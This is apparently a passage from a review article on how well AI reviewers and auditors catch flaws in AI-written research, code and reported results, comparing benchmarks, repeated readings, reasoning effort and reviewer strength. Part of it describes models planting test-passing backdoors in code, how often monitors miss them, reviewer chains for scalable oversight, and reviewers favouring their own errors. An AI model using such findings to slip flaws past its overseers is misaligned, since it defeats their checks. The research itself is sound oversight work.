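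The models' catch rates depended on the type of mismatch and on how much text came before the relevant code. The table combines real and synthetic mismatches. Models read text in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

| | GPT-5 | GPT-5 Mini | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code leaves out a step described in the paper | 70% | 70% | 63% |
| Code does something different from the paper | 68% | 64% | 56% |
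| Paper leaves out an important step in the code | 52% | 45% | 42% |
| Relevant code within the first 32,000 tokens | 78% | 75% | 64% |
| Relevant code after 131,000 tokens or more | 51% | 45% | 37% |

All three models did worst when the paper left something out. A reviewer can look in the code for each step the paper describes. Finding an omission is harder, because the code contains hundreds of details that no paper needs to mention, and the reviewer has to recognise which of the unmentioned steps matter. AI reviewers had similar trouble with the deletions in Litvak's psychology papers.

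Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 Mini each found 60% of the real mismatches reported on GitHub but only 36% of those from reproduction papers. Omissions from the paper also help explain this gap, because they made up half of the mismatches from reproduction papers.

Most of the leading models also did worst on the most recent papers, which were largely missing from their training data. Baumgärtner and Gurevych suspect that models benefit from having seen a paper and its code before. In another test, the eight best models were given only the code and still found 21% of the real mismatches on average, compared with 40% when they also had the paper. Some of the clues were probably in the code's documentation, and others may have come from the models' memory of the paper. Models would have no such memory of a newly written AI experiment, so their catch rates there may be lower.

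The stronger models raised fewer false alarms. For 20 papers, the researchers checked the reported mismatches that were not on their list. GPT-5 was right about 60 of 70 and Gemini 2.5 Pro about 48 of 51, while the smaller GPT-OSS 20B was right about 69 of 103. Many real mismatches had therefore been missing from the list. The researchers added the important ones, which brought the total for those 20 papers to 129. Each of the three models had found between 41% and 56% of them. A recount by an AI judge gave higher catch rates, but none above 64%.

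The benchmark excludes ordinary bugs, because code can follow the paper's method and still contain a bug. It also provides little evidence about intent, since most real mismatches could have innocent causes, such as a programmer updating the code after the paper was finished.

### Searching in both directions

A model that checks each of a paper's claims against the code can easily miss a step that appears only in the code. In *Dude*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a system that searches in both directions. Some of its AI agents look for each of the paper's claims in the code, while others check whether the paper mentions each important step in the code.

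The researchers tested the system, also called Dude, on the 92 real mismatches. These are the results with OpenAI's GPT-5.4:

| Reviewer | Catch rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 58.7% | 91.5% |
| One agent told to search in both directions | 64.1% | 84.3% |
| Several agents searching in both directions | 75.0% | 74.2% |
| Dude | 80.4% | 93.7% |

With DeepSeek V4, a Chinese open-weight model, Dude's catch rate was 75.0% and its precision was 93.2%.

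Simply dividing the work among several agents found more mismatches but also raised more false alarms. An agent might read a specific method into a general statement in the paper, then flag the code for using a different one. Another might report that the paper omitted routine setup. Dude reduces the first problem by having its agents reread the paper to clarify the claim, usually within two rounds. It reduces the second by filtering out steps that don't matter to the paper's subject. For example, storing a model's numbers in a more compact form is essential in a paper about compressing models, but not in one about a new classifier design.

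With the filters on, Dude found 74 of the 92 mismatches. When the researchers switched them off, it found 75, but its precision fell to 74.3%. Dude improved most over a single agent on omissions from the paper, where its catch rate was 28.5 percentage points higher on average across four models. With GPT-5.4, it used only 7% more tokens than the single agent.

The precision figures leave out correct findings that were not among the 92 known mismatches. This avoids counting them as false alarms, but the figures then don't cover everything a user would have to read.

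Dude's 80.4% isn't directly comparable with the 46.7% in the original benchmark. A single agent using GPT-5.4 already found 58.7%, and the two tests used different AI judges to match findings to the list. Public reports of some of the mismatches may also have been in newer models' training data. Dude's results on 20 other papers from recent conferences ease that concern. It reported 45 valid mismatches and three invalid ones, while a single agent reported 29 valid and three invalid. Nobody knows how many mismatches those papers contain, so this test gives no catch rate.

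### Numbers from the wrong experiment

Even if the code matches the paper, the numbers in the paper may have come from somewhere else. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) had people try to trace 256 numerical claims in 18 papers written by AI research agents. About four in five of the numbers without proper support were in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run than the one the paper reported.

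This defeats the most obvious automatic check, searching the files for the reported number. In the researchers' data, that search would accept 87–95% of the misattributed numbers. They built a stricter program that also compares the words around a number with the description of the result it might have come from. The program certified 85 claims, and people agreed that 78 of them (92%) were traceable to the right source.

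The program traded coverage for that accuracy, certifying only 23% of the claims it examined. People could trace 57% of the uncertified claims in one sample and 72% in another. A missing certificate is therefore a reason to look further, but poor evidence that a number is false. An AI model with the same evidence recognised more of the traceable claims, but it accepted about three times as many misattributed ones.

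The program had to work out which result each number referred to. The check is much easier if authors must cite the exact file and line for every number they report, because a program then only has to compare each number with the cited line.

### A result that is consistent and false

Suppose an AI agent studies whether a new booking system has shortened waiting times at a clinic. The data file lists three waits under the new system, of 18, 27 and 36 minutes. (The numbers are invented.)

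| | Average wait before | Average wait after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculated from the data | 30 minutes | 27 minutes | 10% |
| Log | 30 minutes | 17 minutes | – |
| Results file | 30 minutes | 17 minutes | 43% |
| Report | 30 minutes | 17 minutes | 43% |

A program that compares the documents finds nothing wrong, because the report matches the results file, the results file matches the log, and a fall from 30 to 17 is 43%. But a reviewer who averages the three waits gets 27 minutes and finds the error.

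If the data file were false as well and listed waits of 8, 17 and 26 minutes, recalculating the average would also give 17. The reviewer would then need evidence from outside the agent's files, such as the clinic's appointment records.

In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, Dong (2026) tested how well reviewers detect this kind of error. The paper is a single-author preprint about one released product, CrossAudit, which combines rule-based checks with an AI auditor from a different company than the model that wrote the work being audited. AI models made all the ratings that required judgment, with no human raters. A third study, on scientific code, is relevant mainly to false alarms.

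For the study of reported results, Dong started with 74 short scientific programs that had passed their tests. Dong packaged each one with its inputs, a log, a results file and a one-paragraph report that cited a source for every number, then made a faulty copy of each package. In 49 copies, the documents disagreed with one another, for example because two digits were swapped in the report. In the other 25, the log, results and report all gave the same false number, which was either 1,000 times the true value or 5% off.

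The AI auditor read each package four times, and a package counted as flagged if any reading found a serious problem.

| Packages | Flagged by the rule-based check | Flagged by the AI auditor |
|---|---|---|
| 49 with inconsistent documents | 49 | Not tested independently |
| 25 with a consistent false result | 0 | 23 |
| 74 built as sound | 0 | 12 |

The inconsistent packages did not test the auditor independently, because its instructions included the rule-based check's findings. The rule-based check found nothing in the consistent false results, so the auditor had to find those errors itself. It usually did so by working out the answer from the code and inputs. In one case, it calculated a value of 1 where the report gave 1,000. The auditor's calculation was wrong in two of its 23 catches, so only 21 had a sound explanation.

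The auditor flagged 12 supposedly sound packages, but eight of them did contain a defect, which Dong had introduced by accident. Most of those reports said the program had read its inputs from a particular file when it had not. The other four flags were mistakes by the auditor. If Dong had not read each flag, all 12 would have counted as false positives, a rate of 16%.

Rerunning the programs caught all but four of the 74 faults. In those four, the true result was close to zero, and the comparison ignored very small differences. Rerunning was the most complete single check here, but these programs took a few inputs and produced at most ten numbers. An experiment that needs weeks of computing or a laboratory is much harder to repeat. The auditor's success also depended on the small scale, because it worked out the results without running the programs. It would be very unlikely to manage that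 for a large simulation.

### Faults in the data

In Dong's other study, reviewers looked for faults in the data before any analysis. Dong made 280 tables of 120 rows each from four larger public tables of measurements, on concrete strength, aircraft wing noise, power plant output and superconductors. Each smaller table came with a description of every column's meaning and unit. Half were sound, and the rest each had one of seven faults, such as duplicated rows, swapped columns or a few values in the wrong unit.

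A rule-based validator, written from the column descriptions before the test tables existed, flagged 92 of the 140 faulty tables (66%) and none of the sound ones. The AI auditor, in four readings, flagged 65 faulty tables (46%) and four sound ones (3%). Together, the two methods flagged 112 faulty tables (80%). A few of the auditor's flags on faulty tables were unrelated to the planted fault. Excluding those, the auditor caught 61 and the two methods together caught 110.

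The validator did well on faults that a simple rule can describe, such as a negative value in a column that cannot be negative. The auditor flagged 20 tables that the validator had missed, and in 18 of them it identified the actual fault, either mixed units or swapped columns. In one table, it noticed that the average radius of three atoms was given as 1.6 picometres although the largest and smallest radii differed by 135, which is impossible. The average was in a different unit, and the validator missed this because its rules did not compare those columns.

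Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, was much worse at auditing the same tables. It flagged 67 of the 140 sound ones, and in at least 48 of those cases its response included a claim that the file contradicted, such as a wrong row count.

Both the validator and CrossAudit's auditor missed 28 faulty tables. By the study's counts, these included all 20 tables in which Dong had shuffled the outcomes among 30% of the rows. Shuffling leaves the values in a column unchanged, so no single entry looks wrong, but it weakens the relationship between the outcome and the other columns. The auditor also missed all 20 tables with duplicated rows, which a program can find by comparing every row with every other. Dong concludes that an AI reader is a useful addition when the material is small enough to take in at once, but cannot replace running the code or computing over the data.

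## How much do more time and more readings help?

Extra readings raise the catch rate, but less than the first reading's success would suggest, because a reviewer tends to miss the same flaws again. In a 2026 test, an AI auditor flagged 10.7% of defective programs in a single reading and 30.0% in at least one of eight readings, but over the eight it also flagged 16.0% of the correct programs. Letting a model reason for longer also raised catch rates, in one case with no extra false alarms. Programmers who review code slowly find more defects, but hardly any experiments show how much of this is due to the extra time.

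### How fast should people read code?

Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, analysed two sets of 371 and 246 programs by developers following the Personal Software Process, in which programmers review their own work before testing it. Reviews at 200 lines an hour or slower found more than half of the defects in code and nearly two-thirds of those in designs. Pace still mattered after the researchers adjusted for each developer's ability.

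At that pace, a reviewer would need 48 minutes for the 160 lines of website code in the 2022 security experiment. OpenAI's contractors spent about 50 minutes on code that fit on a page or two, so haste probably doesn't explain why they caught fewer bugs than the AI critics.

A large case study on CM Crossroads, a site for software developers, suggests a higher limit of 400 to 500 lines an hour. The study compared pace with defects found per line. It couldn't measure a catch rate because nobody knew how many defects the code contained.

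Studies that only observe how long reviewers take can overstate or understate the benefit of extra time. Careful reviewers tend to read slowly and find more flaws, and code with many bugs takes longer to review because the reviewer has to describe each one. Both make extra time look more useful than it is. Difficult code makes it look less useful, because the code takes longer to read and its flaws are harder to find. Adjusting for ability, as Kemerer and Paulk did, only partly solves this, since the same developer can be careful one day and hurried the next.

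Researchers could avoid these problems by assigning review time at random, but there is little evidence of this kind. *Time Pressure in Software Engineering* (2019), a systematic review, describes two controlled experiments that come close, though neither involved reviewing code. People who reviewed software requirements under time pressure found fewer defects, but the difference could easily have been chance (p = 0.342). In manual testing, time pressure clearly reduced the number of defects found (p < 0.001). In both experiments, people under pressure found more defects per hour, so the extra time had diminishing returns.

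Experiments with planted defects often let reviewers choose their own pace. *First Come First Served* (2022) randomly assigned the order of five files, two of which contained a planted defect, and measured how long each file was on the reviewer's screen. *An Empirical Comparative Study of Checklist based and Ad Hoc Code Reading* (2009) varied the team size and reading method, and recorded how many minutes each reviewer took. Because both experiments measured time but didn't set it, neither could show how an extra hour would have affected the number of defects caught.

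### Eight readings by an AI auditor

How often an AI model reads something is much easier to control. Dong did this in another study of CrossAudit, using short Python functions with a median task description of 41 words. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote two solutions to each of 540 problems. It could see some of the tests, but Dong kept others hidden. A program counted as defective if it passed the visible tests but failed the hidden ones, and as correct if it passed both. There were 110 defective programs, and Dong drew 150 of the 910 correct ones at random.

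These flaws were Haiku's own mistakes, not planted ones. They had also survived a first round of testing, so they were probably harder to find than most bugs a model makes.

The auditor, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, read each program eight times along with its task description and visible tests. A program counted as flagged if the auditor reported a problem serious enough to block it.

| | Flagged in one reading | Flagged in at least one of eight |
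|---|---|---|
| 110 defective programs | 10.7% | 30.0% |
| 150 correct programs | about 4.5% | 16.0% |

The 4.5% follows from Dong's calculation that the extra readings added 1.68 points to the catch rate for every point they added to the false-positive rate. This ratio hardly changed between the second reading and the eighth. But each new reading added less, with the fourth raising the pooled catch rate by 2.9 points and the eighth by 1.9. Dong had decided beforehand to treat the curve as flat only if the last reading added less than one point, so by that standard the curve was still rising.

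All these figures are approximate because the defective programs came from only 56 different problems. The 95% confidence interval for the 30.0% figure runs from 20.0% to 40.7%.

### Why did eight readings catch 30% and not 60%?

Suppose that every reading had a 10.7% chance of catching any given flaw, regardless of what the other readings found. The chance of at least one catch in eight readings would be:

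1 − (1 − 0.107)⁸ = 1 − 0.893⁸ ≈ 0.60

The auditor caught half as many. The number of readings that flagged each program shows why:

| Readings that flagged the program | Expected number of programs if all flaws were equally hard and readings independent | Actual number |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44 | 77 |
| Exactly one | 43 | 17 |
| Two or more | 23 | 16 |

A single-reading rate of 10.7% means that the auditor raised 94 flags in its 880 readings of defective programs. Seventeen programs received one flag each, so the other 16 flagged programs received 77 in total, or almost five each. The auditor repeatedly found the same few flaws and missed many others.

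Rereading won't help if the reviewer lacks the necessary information. Dong pooled these readings with others from two more models and found 57 defective programs that nobody had flagged. Two AI raters agreed that in 44 of the 57, the task description did not make clear what the program should do in the case where it failed the hidden tests. A human reviewer might well have passed these programs too. The raters were not independent, since one was the AI agent that ran the study and the other was one of the auditors. But a third model, asked a somewhat different question, also judged 38 of the 57 descriptions to be incomplete in this way.

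The auditor may be able to catch other flaws, but only rarely. If it has a 2% chance of catching a flaw in each reading, it will miss that flaw in all eight readings about 85% of the time (0.98⁸). Dong therefore warns against treating the flaws missed so far as impossible to find. After 40 readings by five models, one of which also read the programs with an extra instruction, the number of unflagged programs fell from 57 to 32.

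### One extra sentence

The extra instruction told the auditor to "find what the visible tests do not cover". Dong first tried it on 56 of the defective programs. In a single reading, the auditor flagged 25 of them with the instruction and 10 without it. It also flagged seven more of 56 correct programs with the instruction than without it, an increase of 12.5 percentage points that could have been due to chance.

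Dong then ran eight readings with the instruction on the full set:

| Eight readings | Defective programs flagged | Correct programs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Without the sentence | 33 of 110 (30.0%) | 16.0% |
| With the sentence | 67 of 110 (60.9%) | 36.7% |

The sentence raised the catch rate by about 1.5 points for each point it added to the false-positive rate. That is slightly less than the extra readings gained, but the sentence takes no extra readings. It also worked with a different auditor, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, raising the catch rate over four readings by 20.9 points and the false-positive rate by 8.0.

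Programmers also caught far more vulnerabilities when asked to look for security problems. In Dong's study, the sentence made the auditor flag more programs, but it is less clear that the auditor understood more of the flaws. A flag counted as a catch even if the auditor gave the wrong reason. After one round of revision, programs reviewed with the sentence passed the hidden tests 5.4 percentage points more often than those reviewed without it, but that difference could be chance, so the study doesn't establish that the sentence led to better programs.

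### Letting the model reason for longer

Many AI models have a setting for how much they reason before answering. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested how this setting affects the checking of mathematical proofs. Three leading models wrote 200 solutions to recent competition problems, and human experts marked each of the 1,860 steps as right or wrong. The AI reviewers then had to mark the same steps.

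The researchers scored the reviewers with a balanced F1, which is high only if a reviewer does well on both the correct and the incorrect steps. Raising the reasoning effort from low to high improved the score of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B from 61.5 to 74.6 and that of the smaller gpt-oss-20B from 59.7 to 70.9. GPT-5's score rose by 12.3% in relative terms, to 85.8.

Pandit and colleagues also tried to match the gain by running gpt-oss-20B up to 16 times at low effort and taking a majority vote on each step, but this barely helped. They suggest that checking a proof requires working through it in order, so one careful reading is better than many quick ones. The vote may also be part of the reason, because it discards an error that only three of 16 readings notice, whereas Dong's method would have counted that error as caught.

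For code, *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested three Claude models as reviewers of 90 changes that AI agents had made to Django, a widely used web framework. All 90 had passed the standard tests, but stricter tests and a later check of the labels showed that 55 were wrong. The reviewers could read the whole code base and run their own tests. Each cell gives the catch rate, then the false-positive rate.

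| Reviewer | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 33% / 6% | 53% / 6% | 55% / 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 35% / 6% | 40% / 9% | 51% / 9% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 22% / 6% | 36% / 20% | 49% / 11% |

The false-positive rates come from only 35 correct changes, so each false alarm adds about three percentage points. The figures for Sonnet and Haiku also count 15 reviews without a usable verdict as rejections.

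Opus made almost all of its gain between low and medium effort. At high effort, it caught one more wrong change than at medium, and its average cost per review rose from 9.5 to 12 cents. The smaller models kept improving at high effort, where Haiku caught nearly as many wrong changes as Opus did at medium, for less than a cent per review.

The stricter tests may have been too strict. An AI model judged that in 32 of the 55 cases, the tests checked for behaviour that the original bug report did not require. Without those cases, none of the three models shows a statistically clear improvement from low to high effort. But Opus's estimated gain is still 22 percentage points, so much of the lost certainty comes from the smaller sample.

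More effort may also change how a model judges a flaw it has already seen. In 111 of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong change, the reviewer described the defect that made it wrong but decided that it didn't justify a rejection. That decision was reasonable if the bug report didn't require the behaviour in question.

Longer reasoning helps more with some tasks than others. *LSR-Ben* (2026) found that it generally helped models identify errors in logical and scientific reasoning, but worked less well on analogies, where the models tended to overthink. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested whether models notice omissions in clinical notes, and found that a two-stage check outperformed a single overall judgment. A rerun with reasoning turned off showed that the extra reasoning was not the source of the gain. For omissions, telling the model which facts to look for may matter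 more than giving it longer to think.

### Another reading or another model?

Running the same model again changes only the random choices it makes while writing its answer, and its knowledge and habits stay the same. A different model was trained differently and may not have the same gaps, which would explain why Litvak found more errors by combining systems but not by rerunning one.

The Django experiment supports the same conclusion. Shen and colleagues repeated 20 of Opus's high-effort reviews, and the verdict never changed, so rereading would have added nothing. However, Haiku at high effort rejected five wrong changes that Opus at medium effort had accepted. Together they caught 34 of the 55 wrong changes (62%), compared with 29 (53%) for Opus alone. They would also have rejected between four and six of the 35 correct changes, compared with two for Opus alone. These numbers are small,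 and both models come from the same company. Models from different companies might make fewer of the same mistakes.

Dong's results show that varied readings can also produce many false positives. Twenty readings by three models caught 48.2% of the defective programs and flagged 36.0% of the correct ones. GPT-5.6 Terra with the extra sentence caught 60.9% at almost the same false-positive rate. The 20 readings were less varied than they sound, because eight came from Claude Haiku 4.5 at a setting that makes a model give nearly the same answer every time.

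Other evidence on combining models is mixed. *SWR-Bench* (2025) had a model merge several reviews of the same code change into one report, which markedly improved F1 whether the reviews came from one model or several. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) is weak evidence against using a second model. It concludes that different models largely find the same bugs and that adding a second one mainly adds false alarms, but its reported catch rate falls when two models' findings are combined, which is impossible if every finding is kept.

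Repeated readings can also help show which findings are more likely to be real. Snyk, a security company, had models scan the same JavaScript code five times for *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026). Of the 158 findings that matched a vulnerability on its list, 134 (85%) appeared in all five scans. Of the 161 that matched nothing, half appeared in only one scan and 22 (14%) appeared in all five. Findings that recurred were therefore more likely to be on the list. But the list came from Snyk's own scanner, so some of the unmatched findings may have been real vulnerabilities that the scanner missed.

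A user can therefore keep every finding to catch more flaws or keep only those that recur to reduce false alarms. *PROBE* (2026) shows both effects on bugs that programmers had fixed in real projects. Keeping every finding from five runs of Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 gave a catch rate of 26.7%, higher than that of any single run. Keeping only the findings that appeared in all ten runs of GPT-5.6 Luna gave the best precision, but this was only 10.5%, partly because real bugs that nobody had fixed counted as false alarms.

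*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) describes a method with two steps. The first looks for possible errors in smaller and smaller parts of a solution, and the second checks each suspected error up to 30 times. The user can search more to catch more errors and check more to remove false alarms, which avoids having to choose between the two.

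## What if the reviewer is weaker than the author, or is the same model?

A weaker reviewer can catch many of a stronger author's flaws, but how much the capability gap matters depends on the kind of flaw. When AI models planted backdoors in short programs, more capable models produced more backdoors that worked, but theirs were no harder to spot. Stronger models' honest mistakes, however, were harder to catch. A model that reviews its own work is as capable as the author, but it accepts its own errors more readily than other models' errors. It is unclear how much of this is favouritism, because a reviewer that accepts a flaw may have failed to see it or chosen to let it pass.

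### Rating authors and reviewers separately

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treat review as a contest between an author who tries to get something past a reviewer and a reviewer who tries to stop it. They borrowed the Elo rating from chess, which predicts the result of a game from the difference between two players' ratings. Each AI model received two ratings per game, one as an author and one as a reviewer, because it might be much better in one role than in the other. The formula is:

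chance that the reviewer wins = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((author's rating − reviewer's rating) ÷ 400))

If the ratings are equal, the reviewer wins half the time. If the author's rating is 200 points higher, the power of ten is about 3.16, so the reviewer wins 1 ÷ 4.16 of the games, or 24%. If the author's rating is 400 points higher, the reviewer wins 1 ÷ 11, or 9%. A reviewer rated 200 points above the author wins 76%.

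These ratings apply to only one game. To measure general ability, Engels and colleagues used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. A model could be 200 points ahead there and have almost no advantage in a particular game. The researchers expected general ability to make no difference below the minimum needed to play, to improve results steadily above it, and eventually to stop mattering. In tic-tac-toe, for example, extra intelligence doesn't help a player who already plays perfectly.

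### Were abler authors' backdoors harder to spot?

In one of the games, Engels and colleagues had 14 models plant backdoors in 225 short Python programs. The altered program had to pass its original tests but give a wrong output for an input the author chose. The author lost if it failed to produce a working backdoor in five attempts. Otherwise, the reviewer read the program five times, and its majority verdict decided the game.

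Both ratings rose with general ability, but the author's rose faster. In the three other games the researchers tried, including a debate before a judge, the reviewer's skill rose faster. Code review therefore looked like the worst of the four, because detection would fall further behind as models improved.

The explanation is less alarming. Among the backdoors that worked, those written by abler models were no more likely to get past the reviewer. Abler models won more often because they more often produced a working backdoor at all. An example with invented numbers shows how this changes the ratings:

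| | Weaker author | Abler author |
|---|---|---|
| Working backdoors in 100 programs | 30 | 80 |
| Caught by the reviewer | 18 (60%) | 48 (60%) |
| Games the author wins | 12 | 32 |
| Author's rating minus reviewer's rating | −346 | −131 |

The reviewer catches the same share of flaws from both authors, but the more capable author's Elo rating is 215 points higher. An Elo gap in this game is therefore a poor measure of how hard the flaws are to catch. The more capable author is still more dangerous, because 32 backdoors get past the reviewer instead of 12.

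Weak reviewers did fairly well in this game. Even the strongest authors did not clearly win more than half of their games against the weakest reviewers, though some of the reviewers' wins came when the author failed to produce a working backdoor. Other evidence suggests that a reviewer can be useful without matching the author. The cheap monitor in the Northeastern experiment caught most of the sabotage, and CriticGPT's special training made up for a large difference in pre-training compute.

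The backdoor game has weaknesses as a test of reviewers. Engels and colleagues say that many of the backdoors were obvious to people, because they only had to pass automated tests, and that real attacks can involve several files. Some backdoors were harder to spot, including one by a version of GPT-4o that only three of the reviewers identified. If more of them had been subtle, the game might have shown a difference between weak and strong authors.

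The reviewers also judged only programs with a working backdoor, so a high rating could reflect a low threshold as well as skill. The newest models in the experiment date from early 2025, and later models may be better at writing subtle backdoors as well as working code.

### A chain of reviewers

Engels and colleagues also calculated whether a chain of reviewers could bridge a large gap in ability. A trusted model checks a slightly more capable one, which, if the check succeeds, becomes the trusted reviewer of a still more capable model. Every check has to succeed, so the chances multiply. Two checks with a 32% chance each would both succeed about 10% of the time.

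For the backdoor game, their model gives a 10.0% chance of success when the last author is 400 Chatbot Arena points above the first reviewer. This is close to the Elo formula's 9% only by coincidence. The 9% applies to a single contest between players whose ratings in that game differ by 400. To get the 10.0%, they convert a gap in general ability into game ratings and assume the best number of steps.

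Nobody has observed such a chain in practice. The 14 models spanned only 274 Chatbot Arena points, so a gap of 400 is larger than any gap between them. The calculation assumes that the trends continue beyond that range and that a failure at one step does not make failure at the next more likely. Its result is also not an estimated catch rate, because the author's rating still includes its success at making backdoors that work.

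The estimates for the other games range from 9.4% to 51.7%. The highest is for debate, where a judge picking a side at random would be right half the time.

### Stronger authors' honest mistakes

Natural errors show a different pattern from the planted backdoors. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models answer about 4,400 questions in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, and then judge one another's answers. Reviewers rejected a smaller share of wrong answers when the author was stronger. They accepted only a slightly larger share of stronger authors' correct answers, so greater leniency towards strong authors can't easily explain the whole difference.

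Zhou and colleagues found no consistent relationship between a question's difficulty and the share of wrong answers that reviewers rejected. Difficulty mainly affected false alarms, with reviewers rejecting more correct answers to hard questions. So stronger models' mistakes are probably not harder to catch because those models fail mainly on difficult questions. A likelier explanation is that a weak model's wrong answer contains several slips, any of which a reviewer could notice, while a strong model's may contain only one. That would also fit the backdoor game, where every author altered a program that was otherwise correct.

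Review is more valuable for weaker authors. When GPT-4o filtered the answers of two Google models, Gemma 2 9B and the larger Gemma 2 27B, the performance gap between them shrank by 75.7%.

A stronger reviewer did not always help. On questions of medium difficulty, models reviewed steadily better as their answering ability increased. On easy questions, the reviewer's ability made little difference, and on the hardest ones it helped only above a certain level. When the author was strong, GPT-4o sometimes did no better than the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B, because neither helped much.

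Pandit and colleagues are more optimistic, suggesting that a reviewer may not need to be as powerful as the author. The three models that wrote their mathematical proofs also checked their own steps, and each judged a larger share of steps correctly than it had written correctly. However, a reviewer that approved every step would be right as often as the author, so a reviewer only has to reject more wrong steps than correct ones to do better. The models were also checking their own work, so no reviewer was weaker than the author.

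### A reviewer from the author's own company

If a weaker reviewer misses too much, an obvious alternative is a stronger model from the same company as the author. Dong compared OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 as auditors of the short Python functions written by Claude Haiku 4.5, a weaker Anthropic model than Sonnet. The table pools eight readings by each auditor.

| What counts as a flag | GPT-5.6 Terra: defective / correct programs flagged | Claude Sonnet 4.6: defective / correct programs flagged |
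|---|---|---|
| A problem serious enough to block the program | 30.0% / 16.0% | 3.6% / 3.3% |
| Any problem | 34.5% / 19.3% | 59.1% / 34.0% |

Under the stricter rule, Sonnet caught 4 of the 110 defective programs and Terra caught 33, a difference of 26.4 percentage points. Sonnet also flagged far fewer correct programs, so much of the difference could be due to its higher threshold for calling a problem serious, rather than leniency toward a related Anthropic model's work.

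The order reverses when any reported problem counts, with Sonnet flagging 65 of the defective programs and Terra 38. Sonnet also flagged more of the correct programs, and for both auditors the catch rate was about 1.7 or 1.8 times the false-positive rate. This comparison therefore shows that Sonnet reported more problems and rated most of them as minor, but not that it was the better reviewer. Dong chose the stricter rule before the experiment and tried the looser one afterwards, so the reversal is exploratory.

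Differences in sampling make the comparison harder to interpret. Dong's software set Sonnet's temperature, which controls how much chance affects a model's answers, to zero. This made Sonnet's readings nearly identical, but Terra did not accept the setting and its readings varied. Extra readings can raise a pooled catch rate only if they differ. From the first reading to the eighth, Terra's pooled catch rate rose by 19.3 points and Sonnet's by 3.0. After one reading, the gap between them was only 10.1 points.

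Even the 10.1 points don't measure favouritism, because the two models also differ in skill and threshold, and Dong doesn't claim to have measured it. When Haiku audited its own programs, its catch rate over eight readings was about 17%, which was 12.7 points below Terra's but well above Sonnet's 3.6%. If closeness to the author were the main cause of leniency, Haiku should have been the most lenient of the three.

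Haiku also did poorly when reviewing its own scientific programs, where it used its normal sampling instead of a temperature of zero. When the test named the function to check, Haiku flagged 26% of the defective programs and 18% of the correct ones over eight readings. Terra flagged 73% and 36%, respectively. The temperature setting can't explain that gap, but Haiku is a small model and may be a weaker reviewer.

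### Do models accept more of their own errors?

A better test of favouritism keeps the reviewer the same and changes the author. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models answered questions about medical images, and each then judged all the wrong answers without being told who had written them. Even after the analysis adjusted for how lenient each reviewer was overall and how convincing each author's wrong answers were, every model was significantly more likely to accept a wrong answer if it was its own.

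A model may accept its own wrong answer without favouring its own work. If it mistakes a shadow for a fracture when it answers a question, it may make the same mistake when it checks the answer. It would then accept that answer no matter who gave it.

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) found that this problem extends to related models. They tested 37 models on nine sets of problems and compared how well models checked their own answers, answers from the same model family and answers from other families. Models that were better at solving the problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family, but slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families.

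The researchers measured how much a reviewer would improve the author's accuracy if the author kept trying until the reviewer accepted an answer. For example, if an author is right 60% of the time and 75% of the answers the reviewer accepts are right, the gain is 15 percentage points. Gains were smallest when models checked their own answers and largest when they checked models from other families. Gains also shrank as the reviewer's own answers became more similar to the author's.

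Strong models may gain little from checking their answers because they have already checked them while writing. Lu, Teehan and colleagues searched the answers for phrases like "let me check", which suggest this kind of checking. They found such phrases in 96% of the answers from the Qwen3 family and 73% of those from DeepSeek, but in only 1–2% of those from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. The errors that remain are likely to be ones the model has trouble seeing, much like the bugs that Dong's auditor kept missing when it reread the same programs.

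### How much of this is favouritism?

Many studies of self-preference use a different task, in which a model chooses between its own answer and another model's. A model that usually writes the better answer should usually choose its own, so *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used questions with known answers. Stronger models preferred their own answers more often, but mostly because those answers were better. Harmful self-preference, in which a model prefers its own wrong answer, persisted mainly on questions the models were bad at answering. It decreased when the models reasoned at length before giving a verdict.

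Part of that harmful preference can be the result of guessing. Suppose a model got a question wrong and now has to choose between its own answer and a correct one. If it can't tell which is right, it will pick its own about half the time, and each of those choices will look like favouritism. Researchers can separate guessing from favouritism by checking how the model chooses between answers when neither is its own.

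*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) applied this correction to four influential papers on self-preference. On average, the reviewer's uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the measured preference. In 44% of the experiments, the correction left no bias or a bias against the model's own answers, and half of the reported values were no longer statistically significant. Some evidence of bias remained, but much less than in the original papers.

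This criticism applies less to the result from *Verification Mirage*. Its analysis adjusted for how readily each reviewer accepted wrong answers to each question, so general uncertainty about a hard question should not count as self-preference. The analysis can't rule out that a model reviewing its own answer repeated the specific mistake it had made as author.

A model that shares the author's mistakes will miss them even if it is completely impartial. The cause of a missed flaw may not matter much to someone who needs a reviewer, but it matters more when choosing a remedy. Hiding the author's name might reduce favouritism but would not correct a shared misunderstanding.

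### The same work in a new conversation

Where the work appears can also make a model more lenient. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate code changes and other actions. Sometimes the model rated the work in a new conversation, where it was presented as a user's submission. At other times, the model rated the work in the conversation where it had produced it, either in the same response or when a user asked afterwards.

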